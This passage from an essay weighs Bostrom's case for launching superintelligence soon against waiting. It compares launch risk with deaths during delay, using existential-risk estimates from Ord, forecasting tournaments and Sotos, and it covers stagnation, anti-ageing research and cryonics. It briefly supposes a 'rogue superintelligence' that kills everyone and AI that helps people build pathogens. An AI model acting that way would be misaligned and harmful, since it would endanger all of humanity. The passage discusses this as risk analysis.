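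Bostrom's main defender in the discussion wanted evidence from behaviour, and thought nearly all of it suggested that people put the living ahead of future generations. Birth rates are falling across the world. People discount the distant future when they save and spend. Political debate is mostly about the living, and even people who worry about the climate keep choosing cheap fuel. He accepted that most people care somewhat about humanity's future, but doubted that they care enough to override their concern about getting Alzheimer's or losing their parents.

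Some of this evidence is weak. A woman who doesn't want children may still want there to be people in 2200, just as someone who doesn't want to farm still wants food. Judged by their behaviour, people also don't seem to want 1,400 years of life very much. Another commenter observed that societies give extreme longevity no priority and that people mostly treat it as a neurotic wish of the selfish rich. A defender who dismisses concern for posterity because people spend so little on it would have to dismiss the desire for extreme longevity for the same reason.

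The defender's best evidence was a survey in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), in which Schubert, Caviola and Faber put Parfit's comparison to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most thought that extinction should be prevented, but they didn't find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but from which humanity recovers. This suggests that Parfit's judgment is not the common one.

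But other results from the same study support Bostrom's opponents. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, when the extinction involved less direct harm to people, or when it meant losing an extremely good future. Bostrom's argument supposes that advanced AI could bring such a future, with long and healthy lives in a much richer world. People who believe in that future therefore have more reason to mind losing the generations who would have shared it.

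### How much concern for the future changes the answer?

The reader who objected to equating a 97% risk with killing 97% of people also tested how much the results depend on counting only people now alive. He programmed Bostrom's basic timing model, in which the launch risk falls by a fixed fraction each year while people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, and found the launch date that maximizes the life expectancy of people now alive. He then assumed they would give up 10% of that life expectancy for the sake of all later generations, and delayed the launch until they had lost that much. To check his program, he reproduced Bostrom's table of waiting times and found a misprint. For a launch risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

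In one example, the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. People who care only about their own lifespan would launch after eight months, when the risk is 19%, and expect 1,120 years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that, they would wait 11 years, when the risk is about 6%, and still expect 1,008. In every case in Bostrom's table, such a sacrifice delays the launch by at least four years, and in many cases by 10 to 20.

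The reader also tried having people give up half of their life expectancy. The delay was at least 28 years in every case, and people who started with a launch risk of 20% or less could still expect to live more than 550 years. In the example above, they would wait about 38 years and the launch risk would fall below 0.5%. Giving up the first tenth of their life expectancy cuts the risk by 12 percentage points, and giving up another four-tenths cuts it by only 6 more.

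The minimum delays are less impressive than they look, because they follow from the death rate. At 2.5% a year, a tenth of people die in about four years and half in about 28. The reader's method would give the same delays even if safety research achieved nothing, and he acknowledged that the sacrifice would then be fruitless. The method sets the size of the sacrifice without assessing whether the benefit is worth it.

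He described the 10% sacrifice as a mild departure from the person-affecting view, but justifying it requires considerable concern for posterity. In the example, each person gives up 112 years of life expectancy to lower the risk of extinction by 12 percentage points. That is worthwhile only for someone who values humanity's survival, apart from their own, at more than 900 years of their own life.

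A more direct test is to assign a value to humanity's survival and calculate the best launch date. The table does this for the same example, measuring that value in years of one's own life.

| Value placed on humanity's survival | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 19% |
| 140 years | 17 months | 17% |
| 1,400 years | 7 years | 9% |
| 14,000 years | 28 years | 1% |

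Someone who cares about humanity's survival a tenth as much as about his own 1,400 years would wait only nine months longer than someone who doesn't care about it at all. Someone who cares about both equally would wait seven years and halve the risk. So critics are right that the moral assumption can change the answer greatly, but a slight concern for humanity's survival changes it little.

All these waits are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people would die early in a delay. In the model, nearly a quarter of the people now alive die within 11 years, but the true figure would be about a tenth. With the true figure, and a launch risk of 6% at the end, the average person would have a higher life expectancy after waiting 11 years than after eight months, so the longer wait would not require the 10% sacrifice.

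The table also leaves out the chance that something other than AI ends humanity during the wait. For people who care most about humanity's survival, this risk is the main drawback of waiting. If it were 0.1% a year, a 28-year wait would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 3 percentage points, while safer AI would raise it by about 18. If it were 1% a year, the wait would lower that chance by about 24 points, and even someone who cared only about civilization would want to launch sooner.

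## How high is the risk to civilization without advanced AI?

A civilization with a 0.1% chance of ending each year can expect to last a thousand years, and one with a 1% chance can expect a hundred. The first would lose little by spending decades preparing for a dangerous operation, while the second would have reason to hurry. The evidence is good enough to rule out a high risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but it is poor for weapons and new technologies, which most people who study the question think are far more dangerous.

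### Natural disasters

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a limit on the yearly risk from how long humans have survived, because there are no past human extinctions to count. If the yearly chance of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given it a one-in-ten chance, so the true risk is probably below that too. Applying the same one-in-ten test to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the figure to 1 in 870,000.

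Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. Suppose that a species like ours always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop science. Then everyone who looks back will find 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous their planet is, and they can't infer the risk from that record. But if the time can vary, the survivors on a very dangerous planet will mostly be those who developed science early, so a long history is some evidence against high risk. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model, this bias never raises the upper bound by as much as a factor of two. They also checked the bound against other species. *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.7 million years, and even the highest estimates of mammal extinction rates are below the bound.

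The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field, cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound doesn't account for how old hazards could interact with the fragile systems of modern life. Hunter-gatherers might survive a volcanic winter that would starve a city dependent on imported grain. The record is also evidence only about extinction, since civilization didn't exist for most of those 200,000 years.

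Still, a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 adds up to about 1 in 8,700 over a century. If nature were the only threat, civilization would be like a healthy patient who doesn't need surgery. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought human-made dangers were probably much greater. They noted that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if just one in a thousand nuclear wars would end in extinction, that crisis alone carried an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their upper limit for the yearly risk from nature.

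### Ord's table

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of human-made risk in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. He attributed the largest part of this to unaligned AI, and the table gives the rest.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
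| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 |

Together these come to about 9% for the century, or 0.09% a year, which gives civilization a life expectancy of about 1,100 years. About 0.8% of people die each year, so on Ord's figures humanity's yearly risk is about a ninth of the average person's.

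Almost three-fifths of that 9% comes from the two rows that name no particular danger. Including them is reasonable in a way, since nobody in 1920 would have put nuclear weapons on such a list. But it means that most of the estimated risk is a guess about dangers nobody has yet described. Ord offered his figures only to indicate the right order of magnitude. If his total is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, civilization's life expectancy could be under 400 years or over 3,000.

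Engineered pandemics make up most of the remainder, and specialists disagree about them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Ord's 1 in 30 with a 2017 study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low but did not rule it out. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's figures for both pandemics and climate change are too high. But in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. They feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. This danger was not well known when Ord wrote, and his row for unforeseen dangers was meant to cover risks of this sort.

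Nuclear war has a low figure in the table because it would probably leave survivors. One team of modellers estimated that smoke from burning cities after a war between the United States and Russia could cause a famine that kills more than five billion people. Another team expects much less smoke. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that even the worse case is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors less able to cope with the next disaster. Someone who counts only people now alive should worry about nuclear war far more than the table suggests, because five billion deaths would be most of those people.

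*The Precipice Revisited* (Ord, 2024), a talk given four years after the book came out, reported that the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were well below the worst of the standard scenarios, and climate scientists had become more confident that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would not warm the planet by more than 5°C. But the risk of nuclear war had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in early 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for nuclear peace work had withdrawn.

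These changes are important for other reasons, but they barely change the total risk. Doubling Ord's estimate for nuclear war would raise the century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Pandemics contribute far more to the total, and Ord found some developments that lowered their risk and others that raised it. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, far sooner than experts had expected. But governments spent little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI was making it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to build a pathogen.

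### What forecasters think

Ord's numbers are one man's judgment. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, collected the judgments of 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. For four months they made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to change one another's minds, with prizes for both accuracy and persuasion.

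The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that Ord's total is 16 times the superforecasters' extinction figure and about two and a half times the experts'.

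The experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Subtracting these from their medians for extinction from any cause leaves roughly 3% and 0.6% for everything else, though medians do not strictly subtract. Over the 78 years to 2100, that is a yearly risk of about 0.04% according to the experts and 0.008% according to the superforecasters. Ord's rate is more than twice the experts' and about eleven times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap exists because Ord also counted outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential.

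The groups also disagreed with Ord about what the main dangers are. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered pandemics were more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. If the best-informed guesses differ this much about where the risk comes from, their rough agreement that the total is below 10% is not very reassuring.

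Both groups' estimates may be unreliable. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and only 14 specialists in biological risk answered the questions on pathogens at the start and seven at the end. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The answer format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody knows how much less.

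*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of argument. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-range questions were known, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found the two groups about equally accurate. So there is no good reason yet to trust one more than the other about 2100. Even a clear difference in accuracy would have settled little, because there are no good data on whether people who predict the next year well can also predict the next century, as the forum post *Is it so much to ask* notes.

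### A much sicker patient

All these estimates would make civilization a patient with centuries to live. The physician and retired US Air Force colonel John Sotos reached a far worse prognosis. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, asked how long civilization would last if many people could each destroy it on their own, most likely with an engineered microbe. Suppose that N people have this ability and that each has a probability P of using it successfully in any year. The chance that civilization survives y years is (1 − P)^(N×y), and the time by which it has an even chance of having ended is

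ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)), or roughly 0.69/(N × P).

Sotos set P at one in a million. At that value, civilization has an even chance of ending within 231 years if 3,000 people are capable, and within 23 years if 30,000 are. He found that about 180,000 people had published at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them were capable, civilization would have an even chance of ending within 3.8 years.

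The next table compares his scenarios with the other estimates. Its last column gives average life expectancy, which is somewhat longer than the even-chance time.

| Estimate, leaving out superintelligence | Yearly hazard | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, probable upper bound (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | 0.0001% | 870,000 years |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.008% | about 12,000 years |
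| Tournament experts | 0.04% | about 2,600 years |
| Ord's table | 0.09% | about 1,100 years |
| 3,000 capable people (Sotos) | 0.3% | about 330 years |
| 30,000 capable people (Sotos) | 3% | about 33 years |
| 180,000 capable people (Sotos) | 18% | between 5 and 6 years |

Sotos considered a world where 3,000 people can already end civilization. He calculated that adding a superintelligence no more likely to do so than any one of them would move the date by which civilization has an even chance of having ended only 28 days closer. He thought the world should worry first about biotechnology and about narrow software that makes it easier to misuse. But a supporter of the surgery analogy could use his numbers to argue that a patient with 33 years to live, whose condition worsens as biology advances, has good reason to consider a dangerous operation. Sotos rejected this, calling the hope that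 a benevolent superintelligence would protect everyone "the pinnacle of hubris".

The worst scenario already looks doubtful because civilization has survived so far, though this doesn't rule it out. The reasoning is the same as that used to bound natural risk. If 180,000 people had been able to end civilization since 2015, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the chance of reaching 2026 would have been about one in seven. With 30,000 people, it would have been about 72%, so survival so far is almost no evidence about the two milder scenarios.

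Publishing papers on genetics is also a poor measure of the ability to end civilization. Making a pathogen that spreads everywhere, kills most of those it infects and defeats every countermeasure is much harder than cloning a gene, and a scientist might need a large staff and a lot of money to do it. Sotos also calculated that if it takes a billion dollars, about 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the even-chance time becomes 251 years.

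The value of P is a guess, although he suspected it was too low. If one capable person in 100,000 tries each year and one attempt in a hundred works, P is one in ten million, and the annual hazard from 30,000 such people is 0.3% instead of 3%. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, trained scientists and apocalyptic beliefs, tried to make an anthrax weapon in the 1990s and failed. One failure isn't enough to estimate how often attempts fail, but it shows that having a laboratory and wanting to kill on a vast scale don't guarantee success.

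Treating the actors as independent is a deeper problem, because all of them depend on the same facts of biology. If there is an even chance that no microbe can end civilization, civilization has at least an even chance of never ending this way, however many people try, but the formula makes its eventual end certain. A single defence could likewise stop thousands of would-be attackers. Sotos argued that attackers have the advantage because a disease can spread before anyone develops a remedy, and because a defender must prepare for everything. But Ord describes defences that need no advance knowledge of the pathogen, such as better filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light in shared buildings, and routine genetic sequencing of waste water to detect new organisms early. These would not stop a disease that mosquitoes carry, but they would make an airborne one less dangerous.

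Sotos also used a milder definition of the end of civilization than Ord did. He included a loss of technology so profound that people could no longer send interstellar signals, even if many survived and their descendants might rebuild. His scenarios therefore cannot replace Ord's 0.09% in an argument about humanity's long-term survival, but they illustrate how the hazard could rise quickly if biotechnology became cheap and easy before defences caught up.

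### Does stagnation kill?

Some people who want advanced AI soon worry less about a catastrophe than about society gradually declining. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that he would be very worried about society today if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. The investor Peter Thiel told the *New York Times* that year that AI might matter about as much as the internet did, a modest forecast by Silicon Valley standards, but that the world should pursue it because the alternative was stagnation. Neither man gave a probability or a date for what would otherwise go wrong. Neither is an independent judge of how much society needs AI, since Hassabis runs a company that builds it and Thiel was an early investor in that company.

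The evidence for stagnation itself is better. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares the growth that research produces with the number of researchers. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years or so came to require over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity across the American economy halved about every 13 years, but growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising.

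That cannot go on if the population keeps shrinking. Jones, who also made the model of AI and extinction risk described earlier, examines this possibility in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In standard models of growth, new ideas come from people, so a growing population can make living standards rise indefinitely. If birth rates stay below replacement, growth in knowledge slows nearly to a stop, and living standards level off while the population slowly vanishes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that research increasingly points to a peak in world population within this century.

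Low birth rates would shrink the world's population slowly. If women had 1.5 children each on average, each generation would be about 70% as large as the one before. A world of ten billion people would take about 200 years to shrink to one billion and about 600 to shrink to ten million. Long before that, governments might find ways to make it easier to raise children, or the descendants of people who like large families might come to outnumber everyone else. Stagnation in this sense is a chronic illness, and delaying superintelligence by 10 or 20 years would hardly affect it.

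In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that even a gentle halt to technological progress could be dangerous. He compared humanity to someone climbing a sheer cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if he stays where he is. A society that stagnates at a dangerous level of technology keeps its nuclear weapons and engineered viruses but never develops whatever would make them safe. At Ord's rate of 0.09% a year, the risk of existential catastrophe would be 17% over two centuries of stagnation and 60% over a thousand years. At the superforecasters' rate, the thousand-year risk would be about 8%.

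But those figures include dangers that the stagnant society would not create. Most of Ord's non-AI risk comes from two categories, unforeseen and miscellaneous human-made dangers, and many of these would require new inventions. If we remove both categories, Ord's hazard falls to about 0.04% a year and civilization's life expectancy rises to about 2,700 years. It is inconsistent to argue both that research is coming to a halt and that new technologies will soon kill us, unless dangerous research continues while protective research stops.

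Thiel's worry is partly political. When an economy grows, one group can gain without another losing, and many institutions rely on this. Without growth, politics may become a fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and countries whose people are angry are more likely to start wars. This is plausible and would raise the background risk, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Japan is a weak counterexample. Its economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s and it has stayed peaceful and democratic, but it is only one country, and the world economy was still growing.

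Stagnation may not require such a drastic treatment. If the problem is a shortage of researchers, AI that does ordinary scientific work as well as people could relieve it. The stagnation argument therefore supports building AGI, or narrower tools, more clearly than it supports launching something far beyond human control. It is also a stronger argument against never launching superintelligence than against waiting until 2060 to launch it.

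### Hurrying through the dangerous years

MacAskill's climber might do better to climb faster. Many writers believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", when it is powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise or rich enough to be safe. If so, growth could reduce the total risk by shortening this period.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, modeled this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020). In his model, a larger economy creates more danger, but society can move workers and scientists from producing goods to producing safety. As in Jones's model, people value survival more as they grow richer, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Risk first rises and then falls, much as air pollution has in many industrial countries. Faster growth therefore raises the danger for a while but brings the safe period closer, which can improve the overall chance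 of survival. If safety work cannot keep pace with the dangers of a growing economy, the model ends in disaster at any rate of growth.

In a later version, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell stressed that stagnation is not safe once dangerous technology exists. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite them for the view that growth should, in the long run, make the world richer and able to put more resources into safety.

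The argument works for dangers that carry a steady risk each year, but not for dangers that arrive with new inventions. Suppose the dangerous period lasts 300 years at the present pace, with a risk of 0.1% a year. The total risk is about 26%, and doubling the pace cuts it to 14%. Now suppose the danger comes from ten inventions, each with a 3% chance of ending civilization when it appears. The total is again about 26%, whether the inventions arrive over 300 years or 30. If people need time to learn how to handle each one, hurrying raises the total. Superintelligence is a danger of the second kind, and on Ord's figures so are most of the other serious dangers.

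The model also assumes that a society that values safety more will spend more on it. Spending after Covid gives some reason to doubt this. Although rich countries had just suffered the worst pandemic in a century, Ord found Britain's spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing and the United States' spending worse.

Thorstad argued more generally against the time of perils in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is r in every century, and that each century of civilization has value v. If civilization gets through the present century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by r, so the gain is r × v/r, which is v. Even complete safety for a hundred years is therefore worth only one extra century, whether r is 1% or 50%. When the risk is higher, removing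 it for one century helps more now, but the future it saves is expected to be shorter.

The view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value therefore depends on the risk soon falling to a very low level and staying there. Thorstad examined the usual reasons for expecting this and found them weak. He objected that Aschenbrenner's model ties danger to how much people consume, while most pessimists think the danger comes from technology. Consuming less can reduce pollution, but it does not remove the knowledge of how to make a virus.

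The surgery analogy can also treat civilization as the patient. Let h₀ be its yearly hazard without superintelligence and h₁ its yearly hazard after a successful launch. Launching now gives civilization a longer life expectancy than never launching if the launch risk is below 1 − h₁/h₀. This is the earlier formula for individuals without the weights for quality of life. The break-even risk is 50% if superintelligence would halve the hazard, and zero if it would make no lasting difference to it.

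The break-even risk also depends on whether civilization would become safer without advanced AI, as a patient might recover without surgery. Suppose that a successful launch would cut Ord's annual hazard of 0.09% to a hundredth of that level. If the hazard would otherwise stay at 0.09% forever, the break-even risk is 99%. But if ordinary progress, such as better vaccines and arms treaties, would achieve the same reduction after two centuries, the break-even risk is only about 16%, because civilization would have an 84% chance of surviving until then without AI. People who agree on today's hazard can therefore disagree about whether to launch if they expect different progress from human institutions.

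### Which dangers would AI remove?

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the danger of AI with the sum of the other existential risks. It uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition, and step risks, which come all at once with an event such as the invention of a new weapon. Delaying superintelligence adds to the state risks and may expose humanity to other step risks first, but it also gives researchers longer to make the AI safe.

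He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he found that the state risks, such as nuclear war and climate change, add up to 0.003% a year. If they were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove over 300 times as much risk as it added.

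The other step risks are much larger. McAleese put engineered pandemics and Ord's two broad categories together at about 8% for the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If a safe superintelligence came first, it might protect people from these later inventions, so they would face one great danger instead of several. McAleese therefore thought that building AI sooner might reduce the total risk if the other dangers were greater than AI or growing. He was wary of hurrying, though, because it would leave less time to make the AI safe.

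Comparing the totals for the century is misleading, however. The decision to wait one more year depends on how much the launch risk would fall in that year, compared with the chance that some other disaster would end civilization in the meantime. McAleese guesses that the launch risk would fall by one percentage point, while the chance of such a disaster is 0.09% on Ord's figures. The expected loss from waiting is about half of that 0.09%, because a launch with a 50% risk would have ended civilization half the time anyway. The yearly risk from everything else would have to reach about 2% before delay did more harm than good, and only the two most pessimistic of Sotos's scenarios go that high.

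The comparison depends on a guess about how much safety research would reduce the launch risk. If another year of research lowered that risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, a background hazard of 0.2% would be enough to favour launching sooner. That is about twice Ord's figure, and well within the range of error.

It also assumes that the other dangers are unrelated to AI. A successful superintelligence might detect a new disease within days and design a cure. It could probably deflect asteroids too, but that would matter much less because they are a negligible part of the risk. In the meantime, less capable AI could add to the same dangers. Sotos expected narrow software to make biological weapons accessible to more people long before any superintelligence existed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list military escalation and scientific progress that outruns governments' ability to manage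 it among the ways that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Some of these harms come from the preparations for superintelligence, so they could occur even if the launch fails and the benefits never arrive.

This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before full deployment. The pause would come when capable AI was already widespread and the background risk might be at its highest. An earlier pause would be safer for civilization but might be less useful for safety research. McAleese expected this research to become more valuable as superintelligence approached, because researchers would be surer that they were studying the right kind of system.

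He preferred Bostrom's 2014 proposal to slow technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. Cleaning indoor air and detecting new pathogens early, for example, would lower the risk without requiring superintelligence, and Ord points out that cleaner air would also reduce colds and flu. If measures like these halved the danger from engineered pandemics, the yearly risk to civilization based on Ord's estimates would fall by almost a fifth, so each year spent making AI safer would be less dangerous.

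## Can ageing and disease be treated without superintelligence?

Cleaner air and early detection of new diseases would make civilization safer but do little for an eighty-year-old with heart failure. If only superintelligence can treat ageing, everyone now alive has a reason to want it, however safe civilization becomes. Building superintelligence is harder to justify if ordinary medicine could also treat ageing to some extent.

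The United Nations, in *World Population Prospects 2024*, put world life expectancy at 73.3 years and projected 77.4 for 2054. Someone at the median age, about 31, can expect to live into their late seventies. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day agrees with the UN's data. It means that about one person in 130 is as close to death as the heart patient, with less than a year to live. The others have at least a year for a better option to appear, and most have decades.

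Most people die of the diseases of later life. The World Health Organization counts at least 43 million deaths from noncommunicable diseases in 2021, including 19 million from heart disease and strokes and 10 million from cancer. Curing one of these diseases would extend lives less than one might expect, because an adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Someone who avoids dying of cancer at 80 will probably die of something else soon after. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues calculated in 1990 that ending all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy.

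A medicine that halved the risk of death from every cause at every age would add about eight years to people's lives, since it would give each person the death rate of someone eight years younger. One that removed 90% of the risk would add about 27 years. Lifespans close to the 1,400 years in Bostrom's models would require stopping or reversing ageing.

### Is the prognosis improving?

Life expectancy in rich countries rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), Olshansky and three co-authors examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. They found that the gains had slowed, and concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine markedly slows biological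 ageing.

José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas reached a similar result in a 2025 study that grouped people in 23 rich countries by year of birth. They forecast that life expectancy will rise between 37% and 52% more slowly for people born from 1939 to 2000 than it did for those born earlier in the century. Over half of the slowdown arises because deaths in early childhood are now so rare that they can hardly fall further.

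Demographers have repeatedly predicted limits to life expectancy that were later passed. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest life expectancy of any country had risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840. Even a return to that pace would change the case for launching superintelligence very little, because ten extra years of ordinary life lower the break-even launch risk by only about a percentage point.

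Drugs against ageing itself would matter far more, but none has yet been shown to make people live longer. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, lengthens the lives of laboratory mice by up to about a quarter. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, 114 healthy older adults completed 48 weeks on low weekly doses of the drug or a placebo. Rapamycin did not significantly reduce deep abdominal fat, the trial's main measure, although women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain.

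Another proposed trial, TAME, would give the cheap diabetes drug metformin to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for six years. Its organizers have been planning it for about a decade, and in 2025 they were still looking for most of the money. A more ambitious approach, partial reprogramming, switches on certain genes to make old cells more youthful. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company Life Biosciences to begin testing it in people, starting with diseases of the optic nerve.

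These are small steps. If a treatment entered its decisive trial in 2030 and reached ordinary patients in the early 2040s, around a billion people would have died in the meantime. TAME's trouble with funding suggests that some of the delay comes from priorities, which governments could change without any advance in AI.

### Safer ways to find a cure

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to his book with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false choice. He accepts that people would die if a safe superintelligence were delayed, but he expects a hurried one to kill "exactly the same people". He therefore thinks the sick and dying have better prospects if researchers use narrowly focused AI to help them pursue gene therapy, cancer vaccines and other treatments.

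This follows if a hurried launch is almost certain to fail. But someone who thinks such a launch has a 20% chance of failing will want to know whether the alternatives offer a dying person anything close to an 80% chance.

Specialised medical AI already exists. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein in minutes, which could once take a doctoral student years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The company took about 18 months to get from target to candidate drug, but the project was about six years old when these results appeared, and larger trials had yet to be done.

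Medical AI is also hard to keep narrow. Predicting a protein's shape is a well-defined task, but curing ageing would involve planning experiments, working out why they failed and deciding what to try next. An AI that did all this well would have much of the general ability that Yudkowsky wants developers to avoid. The safest systems may therefore help least with this research, which is the hardest part of the problem.

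Some critics would rather make people cleverer. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the transition to superintelligence, and several readers on LessWrong thought that enhanced researchers could extend lifespans too. But a child conceived next year would be unlikely to start a research career before the 2050s, and about 1.5 billion more people would have died by then. Most people over sixty could not wait that long, though civilization might be able to. The available methods are also weak. A 2019 study by Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average.

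### Preserving the dying

Brain preservation would allow people who die before a cure exists to benefit from it later. After a patient's heart stops, technicians use chemicals, cold or both to halt the decay of the brain, in the hope that future doctors can repair it or engineers can reconstruct the person's mind on a computer. The best-known form is cryonics, which is storage at very low temperature.

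Yudkowsky argues that any AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore someone from a properly preserved brain. He tells people who would gamble everyone's life for their own survival to sign up for preservation, because "it gives you better odds than a rogue superintelligence would". That is a low standard, since a rogue superintelligence of the kind he fears would leave no survivors. It is harder to judge whether preservation offers better odds than a superintelligence launch that might succeed.

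In the earlier example of a thirty-year wait that halves a 20% launch risk, launching now gave each person an 80% chance of reaching the long life, and waiting gave 67.5%, since a quarter of them would die first. If preservation gave everyone who died during the wait a 25% chance of revival after a successful launch, waiting would give 73%. Preservation would have to work more than 56% of the time for waiting to be better for people now alive. That threshold would fall to a third if the initial launch risk were 25% and waiting still reduced it to 10%.

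According to the Cryonics Society, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston cites a survey in which doctors gave a median 25% chance of eventual revival after preservation, and another in which neuroscientists gave a median 40% chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain. He uses these figures to argue that a plausible way to preserve people until future medicine can treat them would reduce the pressure to rush AI. The Cryonics Society likes the idea but calls his essay speculative commentary, not a research result.

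The surveys measure opinion about something nobody has done, and Zeleznikow-Johnston, who helped run them, has written a book advocating the abolition of death. The neuroscientists' median estimate for the first computer emulation of a human brain was about 2125. Preserved patients would therefore need about a century of careful storage, unless superintelligence arrived sooner.

There is some laboratory evidence that brains can be preserved. In 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a whole pig brain so well that the connections between its neurons remained visible under an electron microscope. In people, such connections probably store much of memory. But the method fixes the brain with glutaraldehyde, a chemical that makes ordinary biological revival impossible. The patient would need extraordinary repair or a digital copy, and some people doubt that a copy would be the same person.

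Preservation methods that might allow biological revival have worked only on tiny animals and single organs. Researchers vitrified nematode worms, cooling them to a glass-like state without ice, and found that they still remembered a smell after warming. Another team vitrified rat kidneys, stored them for up to 100 days and transplanted them successfully. Nobody has done the same with a whole mammal. Patients also arrive in worse condition than laboratory animals, because the law usually requires them to be declared dead before preservation starts, and brain tissue deteriorates quickly once blood stops flowing.

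In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing cryonics methods had been good enough for decades. He objected that hardly anyone uses them, partly because preservation takes people away from their friends and their place in society. Cryonics organizations have preserved only several hundred people since 1967.

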